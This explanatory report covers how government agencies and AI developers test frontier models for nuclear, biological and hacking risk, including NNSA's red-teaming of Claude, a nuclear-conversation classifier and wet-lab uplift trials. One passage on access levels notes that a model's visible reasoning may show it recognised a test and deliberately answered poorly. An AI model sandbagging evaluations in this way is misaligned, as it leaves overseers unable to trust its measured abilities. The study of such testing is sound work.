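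The type of agreement that Anthropic and NNSA used is not public, and neither is the one that OpenAI and Los Alamos used. The latter was probably not a strategic partnership project, because the sponsor of such a project pays the full cost, and Los Alamos paid for its study with OpenAI from its own research programme. OpenAI contributed models and technical help, which would fit either a CRADA or a looser arrangement backed by a nondisclosure agreement.

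CAISI has signed at least one CRADA, though not with an AI developer. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) names the partner as OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data that its owners don't want to hand over. CAISI and OpenMined are studying how to evaluate a model when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. If this works, an agency might be able to test a company's model with secret questions without the company seeing the questions or the agency seeing the model's parameters. The project is still research, and NIST's examples are about measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity, not about weapons.

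### Levels of access

An agreement also determines what the testers can do with the model. Their access can range from an ordinary public account to a copy of the model on a classified computer, and one agreement can combine several kinds of access. Each kind lets testers draw different conclusions.

Through the **public interface**, testers see what an ordinary user sees. A correct and dangerous answer shows that the model has the ability and that its safeguards can fail. If the model refuses, testers learn only that the safeguards stopped that attempt. The government investigators who got round four chatbots' safeguards needed only public access, but this access comes too late to influence a release.

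With a **pre-release interface**, the developer lets testers use the model over the internet before the public can. Testers can report a problem while there is still time to fix it, but their results apply only to the version they tested. If the developer later trains the model further or changes its filters, someone has to check whether the results still hold. An early interface may also be hard to use, and people who struggle with it may do worse than the model would allow. The volunteers at Los Alamos, for example, had trouble positioning the camera for the multimodal system.

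With either kind of interface, the model normally runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so testers can't type in classified questions. They may also hesitate to use their best unclassified ones, because the developer could see them and, deliberately or accidentally, train later models on them.

**Safeguards removed.** Access to a model without its safeguards comes closest to showing what it can do. The developer can switch off a separate filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers. Refusals that the model learned in training are harder to remove because they are part of its parameters. The developer then has to supply a version from before that training or train a new one to comply, and either could differ in ability from the version it releases. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies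 that some evaluations used models with full safeguards. A model with reduced safeguards may also still refuse some of the questions that matter most.

**View of the model's reasoning.** Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers may hide these from users. Seeing the steps helps testers understand why a model failed. If a model gives the wrong quantity for a chemical, for example, its reasoning may show that it had no workable method, or that it chose the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and might succeed on another attempt. It may also show that the model recognised the test and deliberately gave a poor answer. But testers can't treat the steps as a complete record, because they don't always match the process that produced the answer. NIST did not mention this kind of access in its 2026 announcement.

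A developer can place a copy of its model inside a secure government network. Testers can then use classified questions, keep the answers from the developer, and find out whether the model produces or correctly handles secret information, which no public test can establish. NNSA had this kind of access to Claude. The copy may still have its safeguards, and the agency may be able to question it but not inspect or retrain it. Anthropic has not said in its account of the work whether NNSA's version had its safeguards removed. The copy may also be out of date by the time it arrives, so NNSA needs a quick way to bring in new versions if its conclusions are to apply to models the public is using.

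The Los Alamos trial avoided part of this problem by using a harmless task, making bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards were unlikely to block help with this, so the volunteers could test its usefulness without having them removed.

### How safeguards can hide ability

Suppose testers ask a model without safeguards 100 questions about making a chemical weapon, and it answers 70 of them correctly.

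The testers then give the same questions to the public version. It refuses 80 and answers the 20 mildest, 18 of them correctly. If the testers count refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 18%. A reader who took this score as a measure of ability would think the model could answer about a quarter of the questions it can actually answer.

Leaving out the refusals overstates the model's ability, because the safeguards let through the easiest questions. The model got 18 of the 20 questions it answered right, or 90%, but it would have got only 52 of the 80 it refused right, or 65%. Testers can't work out the second figure from the public version because they never saw those answers.

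The score of 18% is also a poor guide to what a determined user could obtain. A user who got round half the refusals would get 26 more correct answers, for a total of 44, if those questions were typical of the rest. Getting round all of them would bring the total to 70. To estimate the danger, testers need to know both what the model can do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

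Comparisons between models can be misleading in the same way. The developer's next model might be able to answer 85 of the 100 questions but have stricter safeguards, so that it refuses 90 and answers the other ten correctly. With safeguards on, the score would fall from 18% to 10%, although the underlying ability had risen from 70% to 85%. An agency that tested only the public versions would wrongly report that the newer model was less able to answer questions about chemical weapons.

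## How can a model be tested against nuclear secrets?

Congress made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Unlike most other US secrets, Restricted Data is secret without an official deciding to classify it, so a physicist who works out a real design detail at home from published papers has created a secret, at least in the government's view.

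The government has acted on that view against people without clearances. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the author said he had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for several months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on how far the law reaches.

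Language models raise the same problem. Even if a developer keeps every classified document out of the training data, the model could still combine public facts into a secret one. The Act's definition depends on what the data are about and makes no exception for machine-generated data.

### Why a developer can't run the test alone

To test whether its model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a developer needs questions that distinguish useful help from answers that only sound right. The people who know which questions do that learned it through classified work. A developer with no cleared staff could write questions from textbooks, but these would only test whether the model knew the textbooks. Its staff couldn't grade the model on anything harder, because the correct answers are Restricted Data.

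Having the government do the grading solves only part of this problem, because a grade can reveal a secret. Suppose a model answers the same design question five times, differently each time. If an expert marks one answer correct and sends the marks back, the developer now knows the answer. Sending only a total score is safer, but a developer allowed to resubmit the set could change one answer at a time and learn the correct ones by checking whether the total rose. The government therefore has to limit the detail in its feedback, which makes the feedback less useful to the engineers who have to fix the model.

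Fixing a problem that testing finds is also difficult. Engineers often teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of the requests and answers they want to prevent, but here the most useful examples would contain the secrets. If the government supplied them, the training files would be classified. The trained model might be classified too, which would rule out releasing it to the public. The developer therefore has to target something broader than the secrets, such as a whole topic or signs of a user's purpose, so it will also catch some harmless conversations.

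### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic and NNSA dealt with the first of these difficulties by placing a copy of Claude in a Top Secret environment, where NNSA's staff could ask it classified questions and grade the answers themselves. According to the Claude 4 system card from May 2025, NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, to protect sensitive nuclear information. The company can therefore learn roughly how its model did and what to worry about, but probably not which answer caused the worry, or why.

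Anthropic wrote in the same card that it runs no internal evaluations for nuclear or radiological risk, so it has no test of its own to compare with NNSA's. The company therefore doesn't have to try to imitate weapons experts, but its staff also could not easily tell if NNSA had asked the wrong questions or stopped too early.

Anthropic dated the formal partnership to February 2024 in the system card, but in its later announcement of the classifier it said the work began in April 2024. Axios also reported that the red-teaming started in April. The simplest explanation is that the two sides reached an agreement in February and needed about two months to give the testers access to a model.

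Anthropic said in both May and August 2025 that the evaluations were continuing after the pilot with Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is less clear which later models they covered. The passage on nuclear risk in the Claude 4 card refers to "our AI models" in general, so it doesn't show whether NNSA had tested Claude Opus 4, the more capable of the two models in the card, before its release.

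### From warning signs to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that described worrying conversations without describing a weapon. NNSA meant the list to separate conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned it into a real-time classifier, which the company compared to a spam filter.

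Anthropic then tested the classifier repeatedly on artificial prompts, sending NNSA the results each time and making changes based on NNSA's comments. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, when it was already running on part of Claude's traffic.

This design avoids the problem of the secret training examples, but the classifier only looks for signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon. It can't check whether the information in the conversation is correct or secret, because it hasn't been given the secrets to compare against. It may therefore flag a user who is getting confident but wrong answers from the model, and miss a real secret that appears in what looks like a discussion of reactor physics.

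### What the test of the classifier found

Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The last figure is the source of the "96% accuracy" in the headlines. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

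Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but the three percentages imply the share. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, the results would look like this.

| | Flagged as concerning | Labelled harmless |
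|---|---|---|
| About 220 harmful prompts | About 209 | About 11 |
| About 80 harmless prompts | 0 | About 80 |

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios corrected *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* because it had first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly labelled harmful, when they were harmful ones that got through.

The 94.8% detection rate is reasonably precise for prompts of this kind, since about 220 harmful prompts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%. It may not carry over to real conversations. Anthropic conceded that its artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, which are easier to classify. The prompts also grew out of NNSA's own examples, so the test mainly showed that the classifier's judgments match NNSA's idea of a worrying conversation. If NNSA had left something off its list, the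 test prompts would probably have omitted it too.

The score may also be too high because Anthropic repeatedly refined the classifier. This would happen if the company adjusted the classifier after seeing its mistakes and then measured it again on the same prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic did not say whether it kept a fresh set for the final measurement.

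### Why rare events are hard to catch

Even if the test figures held exactly, they wouldn't show what happens when almost every conversation is harmless. Anthropic says only that nuclear conversations are rare, so this example assumes that one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, that the classifier catches 95% of those, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Out of 10 million conversations, 100 would be concerning, and the classifier would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, or about 100,000. A reviewer would have to read roughly 1,000 flagged conversations to find each concerning one.

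The general formula is short. If *b* is the share of conversations that are concerning, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When concerning conversations are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add five correct flags to the 95, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would remove 90,000 wrong ones. Overall accuracy, the figure in the headlines, is almost useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of these conversations.

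Anthropic's test found no false alarms, but it used only about 80 harmless prompts, too few to show that the false-alarm rate is below the 1% in the example. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts would be 0.99 to the 80th power, or about 45%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about 3.7%.

Testers can show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below some value if every harmless prompt in the test is labelled correctly and there are enough of them. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is about three divided by that value. The table applies this rule to the same 10 million conversations.

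| False-alarm rate | Wrong flags | Flags that are right | Harmless prompts needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | About half | 300,000 |

Generating 300,000 artificial prompts is possible, but NNSA's experts could not check them all by hand. The prompts would also have to resemble real harmless conversations, including the odd ones, and artificial prompts imitate these badly.

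### What happened in real traffic

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment and said that it worked well, but gave no rates and no count of flags. It did say that when events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news, so the false-alarm rate is unlikely to be zero.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that the conversations were about current events. In the worked example, if this step cleared 99% of the wrong flags and kept all the right ones, 95 correct flags would remain among about 1,100. A reviewer would then find one correct flag in 12, instead of one in 1,000. Real reviews would do worse if the second step tends to misjudge the same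 conversations that the classifier misjudges.

Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations in use comes from its own staff. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some red-teamers had entered as part of their routine work, without knowing it was running. That is a better test than one in which the testers know about the classifier. But a red-teamer checking whether Claude will refuse has reason to ask openly, which someone with a real weapons project has strong reason to avoid. The company did not report catching a real attempt.

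Nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier misses in real traffic, and it would be hard to find out. Anthropic could search a random sample of unflagged conversations for harmful ones. But in the worked example, only five of the 10 million conversations are missed cases, so reviewers would have to read about two million to find one.

### Does a chatbot add to nuclear risk?

This work assumes that a chatbot could make a nuclear weapon easier to build. Sceptics in Wired's reporting on the classifier disputed that, arguing that the basic science is old and the main barrier is getting the material. They also objected that secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the partners' claims.

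The Nth Country Experiment, which the national laboratory at Livermore ran in the 1960s, supports the point about old science. Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets to design a nuclear weapon from public sources, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. If they could do that with a library, a chatbot that explains the same books would seem to add little.

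But the physicists had doctorates and needed more than two years. A model that let less qualified people do the same, or qualified people do it in a few months, would be dangerous even if every fact it used was already public. A weapons programme also involves a great deal of engineering beyond the basic design. NNSA can assess whether current models help with any of this, but its answer isn't public.

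The sceptics' strongest argument, at least against the threat of a lone bomb-maker, is that a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium. No chatbot can supply either, and making them takes an industrial effort that is expensive and hard to hide, so even perfect instructions aren't enough to build a weapon. The argument doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and which NNSA also tests for.

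In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic used two levels of danger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower level concerned help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. The higher one concerned substantial help for "moderately-resourced state programs", for example through new weapon designs or much faster work. A state may have nuclear material, or a way to make it, and still be held up by design and engineering. But a state can usually hire physicists, who would gain less from a chatbot than a beginner would. A model might therefore make a real difference mainly to governments that can get the material but have few people with weapons experience. This group is fairly small, but the harm it could do is so large that even a modest chance of helping it may justify the tests.

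Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in November 2024 that there was a national security imperative to test whether AI could generate outputs that "could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". She did not say that the tests had found any such outputs.

The published record doesn't settle the matter. If NNSA's experts failed to get anything dangerous out of Claude, the model may have lacked the information, its safeguards may have worked, or the experts' questions may have been poor. If they succeeded, they could hardly announce it. Anthropic's decision to build a classifier is weak evidence that the red-teaming found something worth watching for, but a cautious company might have built one anyway. The sceptics are right that outsiders have to take the value of the exercise largely on trust, but it could still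 be useful because NNSA and Anthropic can act on results that nobody else sees.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic's system cards contain very little about NNSA's findings. The Claude 4 card has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk, in which Anthropic described its partnership with NNSA and said that it does not publish the results, but that they inform the safety measures the two develop together. For biological risk, the same card lists nine kinds of evaluation and gives thresholds and scores for most of them.

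The difference matters because of how Anthropic chose the model's protections. It released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence it published for this concerned biological weapons. NNSA's guidance may also have counted, but a reader of the card can't tell whether it supported more protection, supported less, or played no part.

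In 2026 Anthropic's published thresholds focused even less on nuclear weapons. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, still had a section of conclusions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Later that month the company rewrote its safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it now commits to keeping at least the ASL-3 protections when its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

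*Claude Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of what was then the company's most capable model. Its two weapons thresholds are CB-1, for known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. The executive summary gives conclusions on chemical, biological and cyber risks but does not mention nuclear ones. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model and the development of rival models.

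Anthropic may still have been monitoring nuclear conversations and sending models to NNSA. It may have concluded that nuclear weapons are a smaller risk than biological ones, which would fit the sceptics' point about material, or it may have left the judgement to the government. But readers of the card's summary will not learn whether Anthropic's best model could help with a nuclear weapon.

### Have other developers joined?

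Anthropic presented the classifier as an example for other AI companies to follow. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Neither Anthropic nor the journalists who covered the announcement named another developer that had agreed to implement it.

A large developer could probably add the software easily, because it already runs classifiers for other kinds of misuse. NNSA's part is harder, because someone at the agency has to agree to release the list of indicators to another company and then check that company's results. The approach also works only for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

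Other developers could have their models tested for nuclear risk without copying Anthropic's arrangement. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow classified testing, but CAISI did not say whether any of those companies' models had been tested for nuclear risk.

By then it was unclear whether NNSA could keep working with Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. The following week, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications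 for NNSA*, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase the technology out, which would have run to the end of August.

Officials could have exempted the red-teaming because testing a model for danger is different from relying on it to do the agency's work. They could also have decided that a copy of Claude on an NNSA computer was what the president had told them to remove. It is unclear which view the department took. Either way, Anthropic can keep running the classifier, since it owns the software and already has the list. But it would need NNSA's help to find out whether a newer Claude model had become dangerous in ways the list doesn't cover.

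## What have trials in a biology laboratory shown?

Biological tests depend far less on secrets than nuclear ones, so researchers can publish most of their methods and results. But most biological tests examine written answers, which measure knowledge, and an untrained person who tries to grow or alter a microbe may fail for lack of manual skill. OpenAI gave the example of mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Learning that a sample needs this step, and even writing out the procedure, is easy, but doing it correctly with a real sample is much harder.

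Skill is one of the main barriers to making a biological weapon. It matters more than it does for nuclear weapons, partly because governments can't control the ingredients as tightly as they control plutonium or enriched uranium. Romero-Severson and colleagues pointed out that a biological weapon starts from things that are abundant in nature and requires only common laboratory equipment. A model that only improves people's written plans may not lower the skill barrier much, but one that coaches them through the work might. To find out, researchers have to run a wet-lab trial, in which volunteers handle real cells and liquids.

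### The Los Alamos study

The ten volunteers were all Los Alamos employees new to such work. The researchers randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use both the internet and ChatGPT o1. They encouraged the second group to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches the web at length before answering.

The task took three days. On the first day, volunteers inserted a ring of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria. On the second, they grew a colony of the altered bacteria and triggered production of proinsulin. On the third, they collected the cells so that mass spectrometry could detect any proinsulin. Los Alamos supplied all the materials and gave each person two attempts. An expert briefly helped anyone who got stuck.

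| Stage | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Produced detectable proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on the first attempt, with three finishers against one. After the second attempt its lead was down to one person. One finisher in each group then turned out to have made no detectable proinsulin, which was the researchers' own criterion for success. (Their text mentions only one internet volunteer who succeeded on the second attempt, but their table of individual results shows two, which fits the total of three.)

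Chance could easily produce these gaps. Five of the ten volunteers made detectable proinsulin. If ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least three of the five successful volunteers in the ChatGPT group half the time. A first-attempt lead at least as large as the one observed would have occurred about 26% of the time. With groups of five, the ChatGPT group had to lead by four people for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test.

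The expert help makes the results harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many volunteers would have finished alone. The task was also too easy to reveal much, since a model can add little if most people can already do the task with the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested making such tasks harder by limiting the time, leaving out some of the materials or mislabelling samples. They also suggested letting volunteers who fail one stage attempt the next, so that researchers can see which stages a model helps with.

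The researchers called the study a pilot. They concluded that practical uplift can be measured and that their results were consistent with it, but that a larger study would be needed to establish its size. They learned more from watching people work. The multimodal version of ChatGPT that they dropped had repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers thought a developer might reduce misuse by having its model refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment, such as a centrifuge, although this would also affect students who need to use it.

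They also argued that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. This makes sense for a study of ten volunteers but is less convincing as a general rule. An agency deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has to know roughly how much the model helps, and it can't learn that from a description of people's confusion.

Anthropic's 2025 wet-lab trial was even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists it as having eight participants and finding no evidence of uplift. A trial of that size is most likely to find no evidence unless the effect is very large.

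### How the study changed

The study in the paper differs in several ways from the one the partners announced in July 2024. Their two announcements at the time also differed on who would take part.

| | OpenAI's plan, July 2024 | Los Alamos's plan, July 2024 | Los Alamos's summary, July 2025 | Paper, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o with voice and vision | GPT-4o | OpenAI models, not named | o1, through text |
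| Participants | Experts and novices | Experts | Non-experts | Ten novices |
| Task | Standard procedures, perhaps including cell culture and separation | Standard procedures | Making and purifying insulin in *E. coli* | Making proinsulin in *E. coli* |
| Result | None yet | None yet | Shows ways AI can uplift novices | Consistent with uplift, but too small to establish it |

Dropping the experts was the most important change, because without them the study can't show whether a model helps trained biologists. After the switch to text, the study also couldn't show how useful a model with a camera and a voice would be, although the researchers expect such features to be essential in a good laboratory assistant.

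Los Alamos National Laboratory's 2025 summary made the study sound more conclusive than the paper does. The summary did not mention the group without AI, whose members did nearly as well. It also referred to purified insulin, while volunteers in the study only collected bacteria that might contain proinsulin. Los Alamos had some stake in the result, since it had paid for the study and funded the lead author's fellowship.

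### A larger trial outside the national laboratories

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 novices, about 15 times as many as at Los Alamos. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in an ordinary biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with no help from a national laboratory. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues said funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

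Most volunteers were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

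Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembles building a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three as their main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

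| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the main measure, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came close, and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the other group. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison leaves out people who gave up and is one of many that the researchers made.

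Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate with the internet alone. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, so it is more useful as a guide for the next trial than as a finding.

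### How AI could help with each task and not with the whole sequence

A group can do better on most tasks without doing visibly better on the main measure, partly because a weak result at one step can cancel much of an improvement at another. Volunteers had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced the virus and finished the cloning had completed the core sequence. The AI group produced the virus 1.5 times as often as the comparison group (18% against 12%) but finished the cloning about 0.9 times as often (16% against 18%). If success at the two tasks were independent, the AI group would have completed the sequence about 1.3 times as often. The researchers' model gave almost the same figure, 1.32.

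A trial can easily miss a gain that small when hardly anyone finishes. If 6.6% of novices can complete the sequence using the internet, and AI raises this to 8.7%, then between six and seven of 77 people with AI would finish on average. But in about 19% of such trials, four or fewer would finish, as happened in this one.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than the rates they found. At the lower rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

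The researchers also found that the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, though Active Site gives the figure as 16 of 17. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people are counted at every step and a group that gets ahead early in a task will tend to stay ahead.

### Was manual skill really the barrier?

A later analysis of the volunteers' notebooks and their conversations with the models complicates the view, which the trial at first seemed to confirm, that beginners fail for lack of manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the cloning task, in which volunteers had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Choosing them is pure computation, so it should suit an AI model.

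The original study counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen the right ones. But many of them had ordered several pieces that included the right ones, then used the wrong ones. By Rodriguez and colleagues' count, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method for joining them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate for the lab work was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

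Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, so some volunteers failed because of that advice rather than a lack of manual skill. Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. Those 29, who had a 41% success rate, were probably also more able than the rest, so the whole group might not reach that rate even if a model gave everyone the right plan.

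How the volunteers used the models may also have held them back. Hong and colleagues reported that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model find the problem. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn from video than from text.

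AI has made a bigger difference on tasks with no bench work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16-fold improvement it reports refers to the odds of a correct answer. An agency that tested only written or computer-based work could overestimate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. The gap between computer-based and laboratory results may narrow as models stop making mistakes like those in the cloning task.

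### The delay between trial and publication

The final version of the Los Alamos trial probably ran between February 2025, when OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT, and 2 July, when Los Alamos summarised the findings. The paper is dated 15 December, so at least five of the 17 months between announcement and publication passed after the trial ended.

Several generations of models came out over those 17 months. Volunteers in one of the two trials could use at least seven of these models: OpenAI's o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5. All but o1 were newer than the model in the Los Alamos paper.

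Active Site moved faster but had the same problem. Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after the trial ended. Luca Righetti, a senior author, counted four frontier models launched during the trial. Writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, he noted that companies often release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it.

Righetti put the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, which he compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. He saw staffing as the bigger obstacle, because four people had to focus on the trial for more than a year. Once the volunteers and laboratory are in place, adding another model costs relatively little.

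His answer is to run a large trial about every six months and use it to check whether cheaper tests, which developers can repeat for every model, predict what people can do in the laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed a similar plan, in which large trials would show where models help and researchers would then write automated tests for those points. Under either plan, a dangerous model might be in use for months before a trial exposes it. Righetti thought this could be tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can tighten its safeguards later. A developer can't do that with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

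Large trials can still correct expert opinion. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, to predict Active Site's results. The median prediction was that 27% of novices would complete the core tasks with AI, about five times the actual share. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After seeing the results, those who answered again predicted that 7% would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial.

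### Results with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled volunteers in 2025 and give better answers to badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but they tested only the models' advice, not whether beginners could carry it out.

UK AISI has made a stronger claim about practical work, though not specifically about 2026 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of its testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks when they have an AI model. But success with a model doesn't by itself show that the AI helped. In Active Site's trial, four people completed the core sequence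 with AI, and five others completed it without.

Developers' recent tests have mostly not involved laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (6 November 2026) introduced 100 tasks that test how well models such as GPT-6 Astra interpret raw experimental data, with no novices involved. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus on paper, using either the company's new model, Beam, or a rival model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial was small and had an outlier, so its result does not rule out uplift. The company says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

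No other US national laboratory seems to have published a trial like the one at Los Alamos, and the published wet-lab trials have all tested beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these trials to be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. A national laboratory already employs biologists who could take part, as OpenAI and Los Alamos originally planned.

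## Who tests hacking ability, and what part do the laboratories play?

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory biology because the whole test can take place on computers. Testers might give a model a program with a known flaw, or a simulated network with a file hidden inside. Software checks whether the model exploited the flaw or found the file. Testers need no volunteers and can repeat the test with every new model, so developers run many such tests themselves. Within the US government, CAISI leads unclassified tests, and the NSA has the main role in classified ones. No published order gives the national laboratories a part in the classified tests. Most of DOE's publicised work on AI and hacking is about protecting the power grid.

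### The process in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) linked the order to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that spring.

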